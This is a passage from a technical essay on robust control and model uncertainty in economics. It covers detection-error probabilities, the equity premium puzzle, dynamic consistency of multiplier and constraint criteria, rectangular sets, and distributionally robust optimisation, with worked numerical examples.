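where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An error probability of 10% means that |w|√T is 2.56. Four times as much data halves the shift that the agent can fear at a given error probability.

Outside this case the exact error is often hard to calculate, so Anderson and colleagues use an upper bound due to Herman Chernoff. The average error is half the expected value of min(exp(L), 1) under the baseline, which is at most half the expected value of exp(L/2). In the Gaussian case, the expected value of exp(L/2) is exp(−w²T/8). With 200 quarters of data and a shift of 0.2, the bound is 18% and the true error is 8%. The bound overstates the size of the error but shows how it changes with w and T.

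They also checked whether the link between w and the error holds in a model where households save to smooth their consumption and the worst-case shift varies over time. For shifts of 0.10 and 0.20, simulated error probabilities were 23% and 5%, compared with 24% and 8% when the shift is constant. The error probabilities are therefore similar in the two models, at least for small shifts, even though the values of θ behind these shifts depend heavily on the model.

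### The equity premium puzzle

The best-known use of the method concerns the return on shares. *Doubts or Variability?* (Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, 2009) seeks to explain quarterly US data in which shares returned 2.27% a quarter on average and safe bonds 0.32%. The standard deviation of the difference was 7.67 percentage points, so investors earned about 0.25 points of extra return per point of volatility. In the standard model, one representative consumer dislikes shares because they tend to fall when consumption does. This model can produce an extra return per unit of volatility of at most roughly γσ, where γ is the consumer's relative risk aversion and σ is the standard deviation of consumption growth. Since σ is only 0.5% a quarter, γ has to be about 50 to match the data. A person with γ = 50 would give up nearly 9% of her consumption to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10%.

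In the standard model γ also governs how willing people are to move consumption between periods, and at γ = 50 the implied safe interest rate is about 25% a quarter. In 2000 Thomas Tallarini separated the two attitudes by giving his consumer logarithmic utility over time and a separate γ for risk. If consumption follows a random walk, in which every shock changes its level permanently, a γ of about 50 produces the premium and keeps the safe rate below 1% a quarter. Robert Lucas was not persuaded, and pointed out in 2003 that nobody had found a risk aversion of 50 or 100 in people's portfolios, their insurance deductibles or the wages of workers with risky earnings.

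### Risk aversion of 50 as an error probability of 3%

Tallarini's consumer values her future with the recursion

U_t = c_t − βθ ln E_t[exp(−U_{t+1}/θ)], where θ = 1/((1 − β)(γ − 1)).

Here c_t is the logarithm of consumption and β, the weight on the next quarter, is 0.995. The last term is the closed form of the entropy penalty, so the recursion also describes a consumer with ordinary logarithmic utility who doubts her model of growth. Barillas and colleagues interpret γ as a measure of this doubt and use the detection test to judge whether the implied amount is reasonable.

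In the random-walk model, a shock of one standard deviation changes log consumption by 0.005 in every later quarter, which is worth 0.005/(1 − 0.995) = 1 unit of lifetime utility. With γ = 50, θ is 4.1 and w is −0.245. The consumer's baseline growth rate is 1.98% a year, and her worst case is 1.49%. Nobody would notice the difference in a single quarter, but after the 235 quarters in the sample it leaves consumption 25% lower. The detection-error probability is

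Φ(−0.245 × √235 / 2) ≈ 3.0%.

Okubo (2018) derived this exact figure in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, with a standard error of half a percentage point. The original calculations used simulation and only placed it between 1% and 5%.

Tallarini also tried a trend-stationary model, in which consumption returns to a fixed trend and 98% of each deviation remains after a quarter. Published figures for the γ this model needs to produce the premium conflict. According to Okubo, the 2009 article gives about 75, while Hansen and Sargent's 2008 book *Robustness* gives about 250. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture on the article, repeats 75, but its formulas support the higher number. Because shocks fade, each one is worth only 0.2 units of lifetime utility, and the opponent's shift at a given θ is a fifth as large as in the random-walk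 model. At γ = 75, the formulas give 0.08 points of extra return per point of volatility, less than a third of the value in the data. They give 0.25 at a γ of about 245. Okubo could not reproduce 75 either and used 250, which gives an error probability of 2.8%.

| Detection-error probability | γ, random walk | γ, trend-stationary | Worst-case growth per year, random walk | Extra return per unit of volatility |
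|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 | 110 | 1.76% | 0.12 |
| 10% | 34 | 168 | 1.65% | 0.17 |
| 5% | 44 | 215 | 1.55% | 0.22 |
| 3% | 50 | 245 | 1.49% | 0.25 |

The two models are rival descriptions of the same consumption data. If γ is risk aversion, the consumer has to be five times as risk-averse under one model as under the other. The error probability needed to produce the premium is about the same in both, and so are the asset prices at any given error probability. This is the best argument for measuring doubt by detection, but it is weakened a little because the trend-stationary figure depends on an imprecise estimate of how fast shocks fade, and Okubo puts its standard error at 4.9 percentage points.

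### The cost of business cycles

Lucas estimated that people would permanently give up about 0.05% of their consumption to replace its fluctuations with a smooth path that has the same mean. QuantEcon's formula gives about 0.25% for a consumer with logarithmic utility who does not doubt the random-walk model. Tallarini's consumer, with γ = 34, would give up about 8%, which seems to make stabilising the economy one of the most valuable things a government could do.

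Under the rereading, she would give up only 0.25% to remove fluctuations whose probabilities she knows, and the rest of that 8% to remove her doubt about the growth rate. A policy that smooths recessions would not resolve her doubt about how fast the economy will grow over the next sixty years, so its benefit would be only the 0.25%. Barillas and colleagues conclude that high risk premia carry information about the benefits of removing model uncertainty, not about the fluctuations Lucas studied.

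The 8% figure depends on the comparison being made and on the form of the consumer's preferences. It compares her present situation with one in which she knows that her baseline is right, but an investigation could also find that growth is lower than she thought. A constraint agent with the same worst case, and therefore the same asset prices, would pay about 15%, because her valuation does not add a term for the worst case's distance from the baseline.

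The cost also depends on the model of consumption. Barillas and colleagues report nearly identical costs for the trend-stationary and random-walk models at a fixed error probability. But at a 10% error probability, QuantEcon's formula for a permanent cut in consumption gives 1.7% in the trend-stationary model and 8% in the random-walk model. The figures agree if the trend-stationary consumer instead gives up some starting consumption and the loss fades like any other shock.

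### Hard to detect, but is it plausible?

A growth rate half a percentage point above the baseline is exactly as hard to detect as one half a point below it. The consumer worries about the lower rate because it would hurt her, and the test gives her no reason to think it more likely. Under rational expectations, people discard every model that an infinite history of data would reject, whereas Anderson and colleagues ask only that they discard the models that a finite history would reject. Read this way, the error probability sets an upper limit on reasonable doubt but gives no reason to fear one particular error.

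An error probability of 3% is generous even as an upper limit on doubt. In the Gaussian case, |w|√T is the distance between the baseline and worst-case growth rates, measured in standard errors of the estimated growth rate. The worst case is 3.8 standard errors from the baseline at an error probability of 3%, and 2.6 at 10%. QuantEcon describes worst cases with error probabilities from 5% to 20% as inside or very near the usual band of two standard errors, but only those above about 16% are inside it.

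The gap arises because the detection-error probability, like relative entropy, describes samples that nobody has drawn yet. Economists estimated the baseline growth rate from the same 235 quarters, so the baseline fits the actual data as well as it can. Those data are about 1,150 times less likely under the worst case at 3% than under the baseline, 27 times less likely at 10%, and about 4 times less likely at 20%. A consumer who wants her fears to be consistent with the data she has, and not just hard to test in advance, should stay near 20%. At that level, doubt explains a bit less than half of the extra return on shares.

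Using 200 quarters of data, Anderson and colleagues similarly concluded that doubt can account for a substantial part of the premium but not all of it. They found that shifts up to about half the size the premium requires are difficult to detect. The later article attributes more of the premium to doubt, mainly because it accepts lower error probabilities. No theory supplies the cutoff for the error probability, so it is arbitrary, as θ is. But the agent can compare error probabilities across problems, which she cannot do with θ.

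The ceiling can also be too low. Suppose the engineer ran all her trials in cool weather. No number of such trials could reveal a failure probability of 0.35 on hot days. Yet if she compares 0.35 with 0.1 as though the trials covered all conditions, a hundred trials appear to rule out 0.35. The test is valid only if the future comes from the same process as the past, and many serious modelling errors violate that condition.

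The test is also simpler than the doubt it measures, because it compares only two models, treats them as equally likely beforehand, and counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent has separate penalties for her models and for the weights on them, one error probability cannot determine both penalties, and she can merge them only if they are equal.

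### Which data count

At γ = 50 in the random-walk model, the error probability is 11% with 25 years of data, 3% with the 59 years in the sample and 0.7% with a century. The same doubt can therefore look moderate or far-fetched, depending on when the data begin. Some dependence on sample length is desirable, since evidence ought to reduce doubt, but it is hard to decide which evidence is relevant. An economist who thinks the economy changed fundamentally around 1980 has fewer usable years, and can justify more doubt than one who would include data from the nineteenth century.

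Measuring growth more often does not make the models easier to tell apart. Monthly data give three times as many observations as quarterly data, but the shift per observation is smaller by a factor of √3, so w²T stays the same and only the number of years matters. Volatility, by contrast, can be learned quickly from frequent observations. The feature of the economy that matters most to a patient consumer, long-run growth, is therefore one of the hardest to learn. Anderson and colleagues assume that she discounts the future too heavily to wait until she can tell the models apart, so she treats the doubt as permanent and does not update her model.

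### Doubt, risk aversion or pessimism

Asset prices alone cannot separate doubt from extreme risk aversion, as QuantEcon notes. The detection test shows that the explanation based on doubt needs less extreme assumptions, which is a reason to prefer it but not evidence that investors have these doubts. The two explanations make different predictions for countries or periods with different consumption dynamics. If investors are risk-averse, γ should be the same in each, whereas if they doubt their model, γ should vary and the error probability should be more stable.

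Surveys of forecasters are another possible source of evidence, but a doubtful investor's answer is hard to interpret. Suppose her baseline growth rate is 2.0% and her worst case is 1.5%. She looks like someone who trusts her model and is very averse to risk if she reports 2.0%, and like someone with mistaken beliefs if she reports 1.5%. The professional forecasts that Piazzesi and colleagues used are therefore hard to use as evidence for or against doubt.

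A more informative survey would compare people who gain from opposite economic outcomes. A mistaken pessimist expects low growth whatever she owns, while an investor who doubts her model and has bet on a recession guards against high growth. It would also help to ask people how much they would pay for research on long-run growth, since someone certain of her model has no use for it.

Another weakness of the constant shift w as an account of asset prices is that it produces the same premium in every quarter. Hansen and Sargent (2010) wanted a premium that rises in bad times, and they obtained it by giving the consumer both several models of growth to choose between and a fear that the models are misspecified. In *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous* (Hansen and Sargent, 2019), the investor especially fears that low growth will last and that high growth will not. A single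 lower average cannot represent these worst cases, because they concern how growth evolves.

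## Robust decisions over time

An agent may fear that low growth will last, or that one failure will lead to another. These fears concern sequences of events, so she needs a criterion for repeated decisions, in which each action affects the situation she faces next.

### An opponent at every date

Let x be the state at some date, for example an object's distance from its target. The agent chooses an action a and receives utility u(x, a). Her baseline then gives a distribution q for the next state x′, which depends on x and a. She multiplies utility one period away by a discount factor β below 1. An agent who trusts her baseline picks the action that maximises u(x, a) + βE_q[V(x′)], where V is the value of continuing from a given state. The robust version of this Bellman equation adds the opponent:

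V(x) = max over a of min over p of { u(x, a) + β( E_p[V(x′)] + θR(p||q) ) }.

The opponent distorts only the probabilities of the next state, and he faces the same problem again at the next date. His best distortion is the exponential tilt from before, with V(x′) in place of the plan's utility, so

V(x) = max over a of { u(x, a) − βθ ln E_q[exp(−V(x′)/θ)] }.

Tallarini's consumer used this recursion without choosing an action. Hansen and Sargent's *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?* (2001) applies the penalty one period earlier, which only rescales θ.

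Over the whole future, the opponent's penalties add up to θ times the discounted relative entropy

D = E_P[ βR₁ + β²R₂ + β³R₃ + … ].

Here R_t is the relative entropy of the distribution he picks for the step into date t, and the expectation uses his distorted probabilities P. If he changes a coin's chance of heads from 0.5 to 0.6 at every toss, R_t is 0.020 nats each time. With β = 0.95, D is 0.38 nats, even though he distorts the coin forever.

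### A linear-quadratic example

In the earlier one-step example, an agent moved an object towards a target and noise then displaced it. Suppose she now does this in every period. If the object is x units from the target and she moves it by a, the next distance is

x′ = x − a + w,

where w is standard normal under the baseline. Her utility in each period is −10(x² + a²), and β is 0.95.

The value function has the form V(x) = −½Px² − c, for some constants P and c. Putting this into the closed form gives

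−θ ln E_q[exp(−V(x′)/θ)] = −½P̃(x − a)² + constant, with P̃ = P/(1 − P/θ),

as long as θ is greater than P. Doubt therefore makes the agent treat next period's distance as more costly, with P̃ in place of P. She moves the object by a = Kx, where

K = βP̃/(20 + βP̃) and P = 20(1 + K).

The table gives the solution for several values of θ. The "push" is the worst-case mean of the noise per unit of distance from the target. The last two columns show the average cost per period, first if the baseline is right and then if the noise pushes the object away by 0.3 per unit of distance.

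| θ | Share of distance corrected, K | Worst-case push | Worst-case variance of noise | Cost if baseline is right | Cost if push is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 16.2 | 26.5 |
| 200 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 1.52 | 16.4 | 23.0 |
| 60 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 2.53 | 17.2 | 21.8 |

At θ = 60, the robust rule's average loss per period is 1.0 higher than the ordinary rule's when the baseline is right, and 4.7 lower when the push is 0.3. An agent who followed the ordinary rule would need about 34 periods of data, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of such a push.

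Under the baseline, the noise is independent over time, but in the worst case it pushes harder the further the object has already strayed, so displacements last longer. Hansen and colleagues consider this an advantage of the method because a baseline can easily miss correlation over time, and the agent does not have to specify its form in advance.

K reaches 1 at θ = 40, where the worst-case variance becomes infinite, and the criterion breaks down at any lower θ. In the one-step problem, this happened at θ = 20. In the repeated problem, a displacement also causes losses in later periods, so the opponent gains more from each nat. A θ that works for a single decision may therefore be too low for a repeated one.

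### A plan the agent would abandon

Constraint agents have a different difficulty with time. Suppose a customer will decide tomorrow whether to place an order, and the probability of an order is one half under the engineer's baseline. Without an order, the engineer earns nothing. With one, she chooses between plan A, which yields 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and plan B, which yields 80. Plan A's baseline probability of failure is 0.1. She considers every joint distribution of the order and the process within η = 0.03 nats of her baseline, and ignores discounting.

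Today, planning to use A is worth 33.0 and planning to use B is worth 30.3, so she plans to use A. In A's worst case, the order arrives with probability 0.39 and the process then fails with probability 0.156.

When the order arrives, she updates each distribution in her set by Bayes' rule. The updated set includes failure probabilities up to 0.219, at which A is worth only 78.1, so she switches to B. The process and her information about it are the same as the day before. But the opponent had been using most of his 0.03 nats to make the order less likely, and now he can use all of them on the process.

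Her choices violate dynamic consistency. Under this axiom, if two plans are the same up to now and one will be at least as good as the other at the next date whatever happens, then that plan is at least as good now. Plans A and B yield the same if no order arrives, and she prefers B once an order arrives, so she should have preferred B from the start.

A multiplier agent never has this problem. At θ = 100, the agent prefers A at both dates: A is worth 33.5 and B 32.2 before the customer decides, and 84.1 and 80 after the order arrives. Before the customer decides, the chain rule for relative entropy weights the opponent's penalty for distorting the process by the chance of an order. The damage from the distortion is weighted the same way, so the chance of an order does not affect his best distortion of the process, which gives a failure probability of 0.23 at both dates.

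Most other divergences lack this chain rule. In *Generalized Robustness and Dynamic Pessimism* (2020), Maenhout, Vedolin and Xing replace relative entropy with a wider family of divergences and find that the agent's pessimism then varies over time.

### Carrying the unspent entropy forward

Hansen and Sargent do not think the constraint criterion has to produce such reversals. They add a state variable r, the entropy the opponent has left. At each date he divides r between distorting the next step and reserves for the states that might follow:

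r = R(p||q) + βE_p[r′].

In the example, with β = 1, he uses 0.024 nats on the order and reserves 0.015 for the process if the order arrives. The reserve counts for only 0.006 because the order's worst-case probability is 0.39. When the order arrives, the engineer considers only failure probabilities within 0.015 nats of her baseline. The highest is 0.156, so A is worth 84.4 and she keeps to her plan.

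Hansen and Sargent see little appeal in letting the opponent change the probabilities of events that have already happened. Carrying r forward prevents this. Along the chosen plan, r takes the value that keeps θ constant, so one can solve the problem with the simpler multiplier equation, without calculating r.

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, object that r depends on what could have happened but did not. Suppose another customer would have paid the engineer 80 if the first had not ordered. Plan B then yields 80 in every case, while A is worth 79.1 at worst, so she plans on B. How she handles the first customer's order now depends on an offer she never received from the second. Their own example is a household whose saving depends on the prices it would have faced in an event that did not occur, even when its wealth and the prices it actually faces are the same.

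Hansen and Sargent compare r to a habit. Economists often assume that past consumption affects what a person wants now, and past consumption depends partly on what she expected to happen. Hansen and Sargent concede that an observer can calculate a habit directly from past consumption but must solve the opponent's problem to find r. The comparison makes r less strange but doesn't answer the objection, since few people would defend letting a lapsed offer change how they run a process.

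Epstein and Schneider accept that the agent carries out the plan she originally chose. They point out that a Bayesian who believed the worst-case distribution would carry it out too, so this is not a reason to prefer robust control to Bayesian theory. The case for robust control has to come from choices in other problems, where the dependence on unrealised events counts against it.

### Rectangular sets

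Epstein and Schneider's remedy is to restrict the set of distributions. At each date and after each history, the agent specifies a set of distributions for the next step only. The full set contains every distribution she can build by choosing one member from each of these sets, in any combination. Such a set is called rectangular. She can then work backwards one step at a time:

V(x) = max over a of min over p in C(x, a) of { u(x, a) + βE_p[V(x′)] },

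where C(x, a) is the set for the next step. Computer scientists make the same assumption in robust Markov decision processes.

Epstein and Schneider consider an agent who satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every date, along with some standard conditions on timing. They prove that she is dynamically consistent exactly when her set of probability distributions is rectangular and she updates each distribution in it by Bayes' rule.

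An agent whose set is not rectangular can enlarge it to a rectangular one. In the example, the original ball allows a chance of an order as low as 0.378 and, after an order, a failure probability as high as 0.219, but not both together. The smallest rectangular set containing the ball allows both together. A is then worth 29.5 today and B 30.3, so the engineer chooses B at both dates. The combined worst case is 0.053 nats from her baseline, well outside the original limit.

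Epstein and Schneider distinguish the set of distributions the agent considers possible from the set that represents her preferences, which also reflects how she reasons backwards. Only the second has to be rectangular. They admit that this requirement can lead to bad results, and illustrate the problem with Ellsberg's three-colour urn. Suppose the agent knows that 30 of the 90 balls are black and that between 15 and 45 are red. A bet that pays 10 on red-or-yellow is worth 6.67, and one on black-or-yellow is worth 5.00 at worst. If she will learn whether the ball is yellow before she learns its exact colour, using the smallest rectangular set that contains these distributions lowers the value of the first bet to 4.44 and leaves the second at 5.00. She now prefers black-or-yellow, and values red-or-yellow as if fewer than half the balls were red or yellow, although she knows that 60 are.

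Rectangularity also depends on the order in which information arrives. If she were going to learn first whether the ball is black, her original set would already be rectangular.

### How large the enlarged set becomes

Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, argue that enlarging an entropy ball in this way usually makes it useless. Suppose the baseline chance of the order is π, and the opponent lowers it to almost zero. This uses −ln(1 − π) nats. Whatever remains of η is available to distort what happens after the order, and it counts only in proportion to the order's tiny new probability. So if

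π < 1 − exp(−η),

nothing limits the distortion after the order. For η = 0.03 the threshold is just under 3%.

| Baseline chance of an order | Nats available once it arrives | Highest failure probability | Value of A once the order arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.22 | 78.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.30 | 69.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.350 | 0.42 | 57.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.894 | 0.65 | 34.7 |
| 0.02 | no limit | 1 | 0 |

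Every detailed history is improbable. For example, any particular sequence of six fair coin tosses has a probability of 1.6%, so after six tosses the rectangular set already allows any distribution for the seventh. An agent who started with a mild doubt about her baseline would end up guarding against everything that the baseline does not rule out. The same problem appears immediately in continuous time, because a very large distortion uses almost no entropy if it is brief enough.

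This is a serious objection to enlarging an entropy ball, but Epstein and Schneider also suggest that the agent can limit entropy at each step directly. With a limit of 0.02 nats per step, the engineer considers chances of an order down to 0.40 and failure probabilities up to 0.165. A is worth 33.4 today and B 32.0, and she still prefers A when the order arrives.

The difficulty is then to choose a limit for every date and history. A constant limit of 0.02 nats would let the opponent shift the noise in the linear-quadratic example by 0.2, whether the object is near the target or far away. Under the multiplier criterion, the shift grows with the distance, and this requires only one parameter. Separate limits also prevent the opponent from saving entropy for the dates when it would do the most damage, whereas a statistical test comparing two models adds up the evidence from all dates.

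Each approach requires a commitment from the agent. The constraint agent must keep to a reserve she calculated earlier for events that have since been settled, and the agent with a rectangular set must keep to a schedule of limits. Hansen and Sargent point out that neither theory explains why she would keep these commitments. The multiplier agent only has to keep θ fixed, which seems the least demanding of the three.

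### Structured models in a changing world

In 2022 Hansen and Sargent took something from both sides of the dispute. Their agent has a rectangular set of structured models and uses an entropy penalty to guard against the possibility that all of them are wrong. In discrete time the criterion is

V(x) = max over a of min over q in Q(x, a) of min over p of { u(x, a) + β( E_p[V(x′)] + θR(p||q) ) },

where Q(x, a) contains the structured models' distributions for the next step. This agent is dynamically consistent, and the entropy ball never has to become rectangular.

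The rectangular set suits an agent who thinks a parameter might drift. If the failure probability could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15 and might change between dates in unknown ways, she has reason to consider every path within that range. But if the two engineers agree that the probability is constant and disagree only about its level, the rectangular set adds paths that neither believes in, such as a probability of 0.15 whenever a failure would hurt her and 0.05 otherwise.

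Hansen and Sargent want to avoid implausible worst cases. They follow the statistician Irving Good, who held in 1952 that a minimax solution is reasonable only if its worst-case prior is reasonable. An agent who makes her set of distributions rectangular only to secure consistency over time may find that her choices are optimal only under a distribution she would reject. Hansen and Sargent handle misspecification with the entropy penalty instead, so that she can have both consistency and plausible worst cases.

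### A taste for early news

The penalty can also make an agent care about when uncertainty is resolved. Strzalecki (2013), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion*, considers an agent who learns the result of a bet at either date 1 or date 2. The bet pays at date 2 in both cases, and she can't act on the news. Someone who maximises discounted expected utility doesn't care when she finds out.

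A multiplier agent prefers to learn the result of a bet early, even if she can't act on it. Suppose the bet is plan A, with β = 0.9 and θ = 100. If she learns the result at date 2, the bet is worth 0.9² × 84.1 = 68.2 today. If she learns it at date 1, the payoff is still a period away, so a good result is worth 90 at that point and a bad one 0. The criterion values this smaller gamble at 76.4, which is worth 68.7 today. She would therefore give up 0.6 today to learn the result a period earlier.

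A multiplier agent prefers early news because it becomes more cautious as the stakes rise, and discounting makes the stakes smaller when the news comes early. A maxmin agent's caution doesn't depend on the size of the stakes, so if it uses the same set of distributions at every date, it is indifferent to when the news comes. Strzalecki proves that maxmin is the only criterion with this indifference in a broad class that includes smooth ambiguity, and that every variational agent at least weakly prefers early news.

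These agents also dislike persistent risk, where a single outcome determines several payments over time. A multiplier agent with θ = 100 and no discounting values two successive, independent coin tosses, each paying 100 or 0, at 76.0. The same agent values a single toss that determines both payments at 56.6. A maxmin agent who puts the chance of winning between 0.4 and 0.6 values either arrangement at 80.

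Economists explain many features of asset prices by a dislike of lasting risks and a preference for early resolution of uncertainty, but they also explain the same features by doubt about the probability model. Strzalecki warns that the two explanations are hard to separate except under maxmin. Under the multiplier criterion, they can't be separated at all in these problems, because an agent with no doubts but a suitable preference for early resolution would make the same choices.

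### Why endless data may not remove doubt

Someone with endless data would eventually become certain that a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads isn't fair. But the coin's discounted entropy is only 0.38 nats, and a multiplier agent takes it seriously at every date. Hansen and colleagues chose discounting partly for this reason. A limit on the undiscounted total would have forced the agent's alternatives to agree with the baseline about the distant future, and her doubts would have faded.

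One defence of lasting doubt is that the process could change at any time. A record of fair tosses, however long, is consistent with a coin that becomes biased at the next toss. A second defence is that each period may bring a new unknown. Strzalecki describes an agent who draws one ball from a different Ellsberg urn in each period and so never learns about the urn in front of her. Neither defence applies to an agent who is sure that the process is always the same, because her old data are relevant to her next decision.

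A maxmin agent can fail to learn even then. Suppose her set contains the two engineers' models, with constant failure probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, and she sees 5 failures in 100 runs. This result is 160 times as likely under the first model as under the second. But when she updates each model separately, the second still gives a failure probability of 0.15, and it stays in her set. She would drop a model only if she saw an event to which it assigned zero probability.

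She does learn if her set contains different weights on the models. If the weight on the second model starts anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the same record reduces the highest weight to about 0.05, and the worst-case failure probability falls to 0.055. In *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment*, Hansen and Sargent combine their two entropy penalties with this kind of learning. The agent uses Bayes' rule under her baseline to update her beliefs about hidden parts of the state.

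### Doubt that depends on how well the models fit

In all of these approaches, θ stays the same however well the models predict. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets it change. His agent calculates the multiplier value of each action under every structured model and averages the results, with weights that she updates by Bayes' rule. After t periods she sets

θ_t = ct / L_t,

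where c is a positive constant. L_t is the logarithm of how much more likely the past data are under the best distribution of any kind than under the best structured model. When the models fit well, L_t/t is small, θ_t is high, and she mostly trusts them.

If none of the models is right, L_t/t tends towards the relative entropy of the truth from the nearest model. Suppose the only structured model gives the process a failure probability of 0.15, but the true probability is 0.3. The relative entropy is then 0.072 nats. With c = 5, θ would fall to about 69 for an agent who kept using plan A. At that θ, A is worth 72.5, and she would switch to B. If the true probability were 0.16, θ would settle near 13,000 and she would stay with A.

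An agent who switches to B stops observing the process. B always yields 80, as her model predicts, so L_t stays constant while t keeps growing. Her θ rises again, and once it exceeds about 148 she tries A again. In the long run she uses A 47% of the time. Lanzani uses such cycles to explain why central banks have alternated between cautious and aggressive policies.

The cycle lowers her average payoff to 75.3, when she could have had 80, because A's true expected payoff is only 70. A lower c reduces the loss. With c = 1 she uses A 9% of the time and averages 79.1. But a very low c makes her too suspicious of a good model. If the true failure probability is 0.18, A is the better plan, but an agent with c = 0.1 uses it only a fifth of the time.

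Lanzani judges such rules by two standards. A rule is safe if its long-run average payoff is close to what the agent could guarantee against any sequence of outcomes. It is consistent if she does almost as well as possible whenever one of her models is nearly right. Dividing L_t by t meets both standards for some c when the same model fits best whatever she does and her models' predictions for different actions are suitably linked. Any rule that is systematically more lenient or more demanding fails at least one standard in some problem.

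A Bayesian who does not doubt her models can settle on a losing bet. In Lanzani's example, she can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails or stay out. Her models put the chance of heads at 0.9 or 0.4, but the true chance is 0.6. The data favour 0.4, which is nearer in relative entropy, so she ends up betting on tails and loses an average of 0.2 per toss. An agent who is too demanding makes the opposite mistake. If she divides L_t by √t, even a tiny misfit eventually drives θ towards zero while she uses A, and she uses A ever more rarely, however small its true disadvantage relative to her model.

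Lanzani also cites Rees-Jones and Taubinsky, who found that about 40% of people think of a complicated tax schedule as a straight line, but about 20% fewer act on that belief. One would expect this of people who partly distrust their own simplification, but it is only indirect evidence that they adjust their distrust to how well the simplification fits.

No single c works in every problem, so the agent must still choose it arbitrarily. Lanzani's results also assume that the true process never changes, so his rule, like the detection test, would give misleading results if trials were run only in cool weather.

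## When the baseline is a data sample or a training environment

The engineer's baseline of 0.1 comes from two failures in twenty trials. Many agents have a similar baseline, either a list of past cases that all count equally or a simulator that imitates the real process. An agent who picks the plan with the best record on such a list will usually be disappointed. Suppose ten plans are each really worth 80, and each plan's average over its trials has a standard error of 5. The highest of the ten averages will typically be about 87.7, so she picks the plan that was luckiest in its trials and expects nearly 8 more than she will get.

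Distributionally robust optimisation is a common response to doubt about a probability model in operations research and machine learning. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define it as the search for the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in a set. If loss is negative utility, this is maxmin expected utility, which they name as the method's theoretical basis. They credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newspaper seller should order if he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf's set contains every distribution with that mean and variance, including implausible ones that plentiful data would rule out. Since about 2013, researchers have often used the set of distributions close to an observed sample instead, because they can shrink this set as data arrive.

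### Why a small ball penalises spread

Let f₁, …, fₙ be a plan's utilities in n trials, with average m and standard deviation s. The sample gives each trial a weight of 1/n. The opponent changes the weights to 1/n + uᵢ, where the changes uᵢ sum to zero, so the plan's value becomes

m + Σ uᵢ(fᵢ − m).

If he must stay within a chi-squared distance η of the sample, the sum of the squared changes is at most 2η/n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term can't fall below −s√(2η), so the worst-case value is

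m − s√(2η).

*Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) gives this derivation. The opponent reaches the bound by adding weight to trials below the average and removing it from trials above, in proportion to their distance from the average, as long as no weight becomes negative.

Relative entropy and other smooth divergences give nearly the same value when the ball is small, as Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, show. They also explain how to choose the radius. Suppose the agent wants to be 95% confident that the best plan's true expected utility is at least as high as her worst-case figure. In large samples, and if one plan is clearly best, she needs a radius of about

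η = 1.35/n nats.

The reduction s√(2η) is then 1.645 standard errors, the same as in an ordinary one-sided confidence bound. The table shows the result for plan A when a tenth of the trials fail.

| Trials | Radius η | Value of A, chi-squared ball | Value of A, relative entropy ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.068 | 79.0 | 77.4 |
| 100 | 0.0135 | 85.1 | 84.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.00135 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.000135 | 89.5 | 89.5 |

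With twenty trials and the chi-squared ball, the opponent raises the weight of each failure from 0.05 to 0.105 and cuts the weight of each success to 0.044, so the engineer picks plan B. Under relative entropy, she needs about 31 trials at this failure rate before A becomes the better choice.

The correction changes her choice only if the plans differ in spread or in the number of trials. With the ten equal plans, it lowers every average by the same amount, so she still picks the same lucky plan but expects less from it.

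She could also subtract 1.645 standard errors directly. Duchi and Namkoong prefer the ball because the direct method can create many local optima, even when the original problem has none. The worst case over a ball stays convex if the loss is convex, which makes it much easier to minimise. In their classification experiments, using the ball improved accuracy on rare classes and slightly reduced it on common ones.

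The 95% guarantee also assumes independent trials. If failures come in runs and the variance of the average is four times what it would be with independent trials, the confidence level falls to about 79%. Duchi and colleagues give a correction for dependent data.

### Sampling error and real change

A radius that shrinks as 1/n suits an agent who thinks the future will resemble the process behind her sample and worries only that the sample is small. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) distinguish this worry from the worry that the distribution will change between training and use. To address the second, they keep the radius fixed however large the sample is.

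An engineer who confuses the two aims can guard against too little or too much. Suppose she observed a failure rate of 0.1 in 1,000 cool-weather trials, but the process fails with probability 0.35 on hot days. The shrinking ball includes failure probabilities only up to 0.116, so it gives her no protection on a hot day. A ball with a fixed radius of 0.227 nats just reaches 0.35. With that radius, plan A's value is 65, and it would still be 65 after a million cool-weather trials. If she uses the fixed radius to deal with sampling error, she throws away nearly everything she could learn from the trials.

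The fixed radius has to come from outside knowledge about what might change. A simulator can't supply it either, because a million simulated runs remove the sampling error but don't measure the gap between the simulator and the real plant.

### Outcomes outside the sample

If the true failure probability is 0.1, twenty trials contain no failures about 12% of the time. Failure then has zero probability in the baseline, so a relative entropy ball around the sample contains only distributions under which the process always works, and Plan A is worth 100 at every radius. The nominal 95% guarantee therefore holds only 88% of the time with twenty trials.

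With a divergence ball of this kind, the opponent can only reweight the cases in the sample. A Wasserstein ball also lets him move probability to new cases, but the farther he moves it, the less he can move. Suppose the engineer ran all twenty trials at 25 degrees without a failure, and knows that the process fails at 35. With a radius of 1 degree, the opponent can move a tenth of the probability by 10 degrees, which makes A worth 90. A is worth 80 with a radius of 2 degrees and nothing with a radius of 10.

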